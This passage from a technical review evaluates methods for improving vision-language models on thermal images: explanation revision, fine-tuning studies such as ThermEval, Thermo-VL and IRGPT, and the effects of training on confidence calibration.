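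That figure makes the method look better than it is, because the scoring rules that produced it also guide the revisions. The rules also seem lenient. When two strong language models judged the answers of all 11 models in the same two settings, they rated the explanations as grounded for only about two thirds of the correct answers. An explanation also counts as ungrounded if the software can't parse the reply. Parsing failures fell from 12.1% to 4.3%, so part of the gain may come from tidier formatting.

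In a separate check, language models compared the original and revised explanations in 1,600 cases. They rated the revised version better overall in 38.1% of cases and the original better in 19.7%. After revision, 5.1% of the explanations went from failing a strict test of grounding to passing it, and 1.6% went from passing to failing. These results support a real but modest improvement.

Asking for more caution evidently did not improve how the models expressed doubt. The judges preferred the revised statement of uncertainty in 10.1% of cases and the original in 10.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This comparison does not measure calibration, since it involves no numerical confidence to check against the share of right answers.

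The method also rewrites the explanations of wrong answers, which could make them more convincing without correcting the answers. With the infrared image and the colour picture, 51.0% of the original answers were both right and grounded, and these made up 87.8% of the right answers. This implies an accuracy of about 58% (51.0 / 87.8), so about 42% of the original answers were wrong.

Whether this would increase misplaced trust depends on the error. In the earlier example about the coldest part of a face, the revised explanation replaced the incorrect physics with the claim that the nose was darker than the forehead, cheek and ears. A user can check that claim against the image, and would notice if the model had picked the wrong part of the face.

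Looking at the image wouldn't help with the polished pump and the painted motor, where the model wrongly picks the motor as hotter. A revised explanation might add that the motor's housing is clearly brighter in the image than the pump's. It would name an object, a place and a thermal cue, so it could pass every check on grounding. A user who compared it with the image would find it accurate and might trust the wrong answer more. Huang and colleagues used language models rather than people to compare the explanations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

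### Training on thermal images

Training takes more resources than any of these methods because it requires labelled images and access to the model's weights. The usual form is supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model on questions with their correct answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more likely.

Shrivastava and colleagues studied two Qwen-VL 2.5 models and fine-tuned the smaller one on ThermEval. The table shows its results before and after fine-tuning, in the same units as the prompt table.

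| Task | Before | After | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count people, crowded streets | 3.55 | 1.85 | 1.73 |
| Temperature at given coordinates | 3.21 | 1.58 | not reported |
| Temperature at a marked point | 2.88 | 1.55 | 2.73 |
| Temperature of a body part | 2.14 | 1.03 | 2.04 |
| Rank one person's body parts | 32% | 56% | 54% |
| Compare two people | 44% | 58% | 84% |

These gains are much larger than those from the prompts, and the trained model estimated temperatures more accurately than any untrained model, including Gemini 3 Pro. The exception was comparing two people, where the trained model scored 58%, which is at the edge of what guessing could produce on 155 questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74%, so the paper's claim that the trained model outperformed all the untrained ones is too broad.

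Training halved the model's temperature errors, but the model still couldn't tell who was warmer. Humans made larger temperature errors but compared people much better, presumably because they can see which forehead is lighter without converting the shade into degrees. The model may also have learned the usual skin temperature in these images, which would bring its estimates close to the right value without helping it choose between two people. Knowing the usual temperature would help less at marked points, where temperatures vary more, so the improvement there is better evidence that the model learned to read the scale.

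Chung and colleagues got large gains from only 600 images, 200 each from thermal, depth and X-ray sensors. Their method adds wrong answers to the training. For each question, the model sees the right answer and three plausible wrong ones, such as an explanation that would suit a photograph but not a thermal image. If a is the average log probability per token of the right answer and b that of a wrong one, the extra loss is

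ln(1 + exp(0.2 − 2 × (a − b)))

averaged over the wrong answers. When a is 0.1 above b, the loss is 0.69. When the lead grows to 1, the loss falls to 0.15. The model therefore learns to separate right answers from tempting wrong ones, while ordinary fine-tuning only makes the right answer more probable.

The table gives accuracy on questions about what the sensor recorded. Each cell lists the original model's accuracy, then its accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, then its accuracy after training that also used wrong answers.

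| Model | Thermal | Depth | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom-7B | 50.6% → 78.5% → 86.4% | 29.6% → 65.3% → 86.1% | 67.6% → 73.5% → 82.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8% → 80.6% → 85.7% | 19.3% → 30.6% → 59.8% | 64.4% → 84.2% → 86.0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 50.4% → 69.4% → 82.0% | 28.7% → 49.7% → 77.8% | 65.0% → 73.7% → 78.1% |

Chung and colleagues call ordinary fine-tuning largely ineffective, but on thermal images it produced more than half of the total gain for all three models. The wrong answers made the most difference on depth images. Training improved counting much less. On thermal images, Phantom-7B counted correctly in 46.3% of cases before training and 49.8% after the full method. The researchers generated the training and test questions in the same way, so some of the improvement may come from learning the style of the questions.

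Thushara and colleagues add a second image encoder for thermal images to an existing model, Molmo-7B. The photograph goes through Molmo's own encoder, which stays unchanged, and the aligned thermal image goes through the new one. For each patch of the scene, the model then computes

combined patch = photograph patch + gate × thermal correction

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much thermal information to add. Both the gate and the correction depend on the question, so the model can use different thermal evidence for a question about people than for one about the road. During training, the software hides 10% of each photograph to discourage the model from relying on photographs alone.

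The training set has 19,500 image pairs and about 54,000 questions, but some of its thermal images were artificially generated from photographs. Training took about 34 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Thushara and colleagues then tested the model on real image pairs, using yes/no questions that GPT-5.1 drafted and people screened. Each column covers a different set of questions.

| Model | Photograph only | Thermal only | Both |
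|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 88.67% | 81.20% | 75.79% |
| Thermo-VL | 88.67% | 82.23% | 88.96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.02% | 86.31% | 76.25% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 89.97% | 78.67% | 85.89% |

Thermo-VL scored 13 points higher than Molmo on paired images but only one point higher on thermal images alone, where Qwen2.5-VL beat it by four points without any such training. Someone who has only a thermal camera would therefore gain little from the new design. Part of the gain on pairs may come from Molmo's poor handling of two images at once, since an unmodified LLaVA-NeXT came within about three points of Thermo-VL. On the thermal half of RGB-Th-Bench, Thermo-VL scored 69.15% and Qwen2.5-VL 67.26%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Thushara and colleagues did not test Thermo-VL with misaligned images, a missing image or a different sensor, and they describe it as a research prototype.

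In the largest effort here, *IRGPT*, Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2025) collected more than 260,000 pairs of real infrared images and text from 63 public datasets, including about 37,000 pairs for testing. They then trained InternVL2-8B in stages, starting with infrared images that resemble ordinary photographs and have closely matching text, and moving on to harder ones. In the final stage, they trained it to answer questions on nine tasks, such as recognising objects, finding them and counting people.

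The base model identified the scene correctly in 46.0% of cases. Ordinary fine-tuning on the question-and-answer data raised this to 82.1%, and the full IRGPT method reached 85.1%. For object recognition, the figures were 77.7%, 97.8% and 99.8%. Most of the improvement on these two tasks therefore came from fine-tuning on them, and less from the order of the earlier training. None of the nine tasks requires the model to give a temperature, and the collection mixes near-infrared with thermal images, so a high score doesn't show that the model understands heat.

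For many images, Cao and colleagues had a language model describe the matching visible-light photograph, then adapted the description to the infrared image. If a detail such as a car's colour survived this step, training would reward the vision-language model for stating something the infrared image doesn't show. The paper reports accuracy and counting errors but doesn't measure how confident the model is when it makes such claims.

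### What training does to confidence

Higher accuracy can reduce a model's overconfidence without making its confidence any better at distinguishing right readings from wrong ones. The model in the earlier example is 90% confident in its thermal readings and right on 60% of them. If training raises its accuracy to 85% and its confidence stays at 90%, the gap between the two shrinks from 30 points to 5. The user benefits from fewer wrong readings, but the 15 wrong readings in every 100 still carry the same 90% confidence as the right ones, so the AUROC stays at 0.5.

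Training can also raise confidence. The usual training loss is 0.105 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and 0.010 at 99%. Once the model answers its training questions correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming surer of those answers. Repeated passes over the same examples give it more chances to do so, and Cao and colleagues used five passes in their final stage. Chung and colleagues' extra loss also favors higher confidence, because it keeps falling as the right answer's lead grows. The model may then also be surer about new images that it misreads.

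The invented figures below show what could follow if training raised confidence to 97%.

| Situation | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| After training, same camera | 85% | 97% | 12 points |
| After training, unfamiliar camera | 60% | 97% | 37 points |

A test on the training camera would show that overconfidence had fallen by more than half, but with a different camera or palette, the model would be more overconfident than the original and no more accurate.

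Chung and colleagues tracked answer probabilities during ordinary fine-tuning and found that right and wrong answers often became more probable together. This does not show that the model became overconfident, because the probabilities are for whole sentences, and all of them can rise as the model learns the style of the training answers. If a right and a wrong answer both become twice as probable, their relative probability stays the same.

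These studies of training on sensor images report accuracy but not calibration error before and after training, so they don't show whether fine-tuning on thermal images reduces or increases overconfidence. The improvement from VL-Calibration doesn't show this either, because that method rewards accurate confidence, unlike ordinary fine-tuning.

Every ThermEval question has a definite answer, so a model trained on these questions is never rewarded for saying that the image doesn't contain enough information to answer. A tester who fine-tunes a model could add some of the unanswerable pairs from the abstention test, such as the bare pipe and the pipe with tape, and hold out other pairs to check whether the model learns to decline.

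Before and after training, the tester should also measure the model's confidence on images kept out of the training set, including some from a camera the model hasn't seen. Any earlier confidence correction needs to be refitted after training. For example, a temperature scaling value of T = 4.6 that suited the original model could make a more accurate model underconfident, or leave it overconfident if training pushed its scores further apart.
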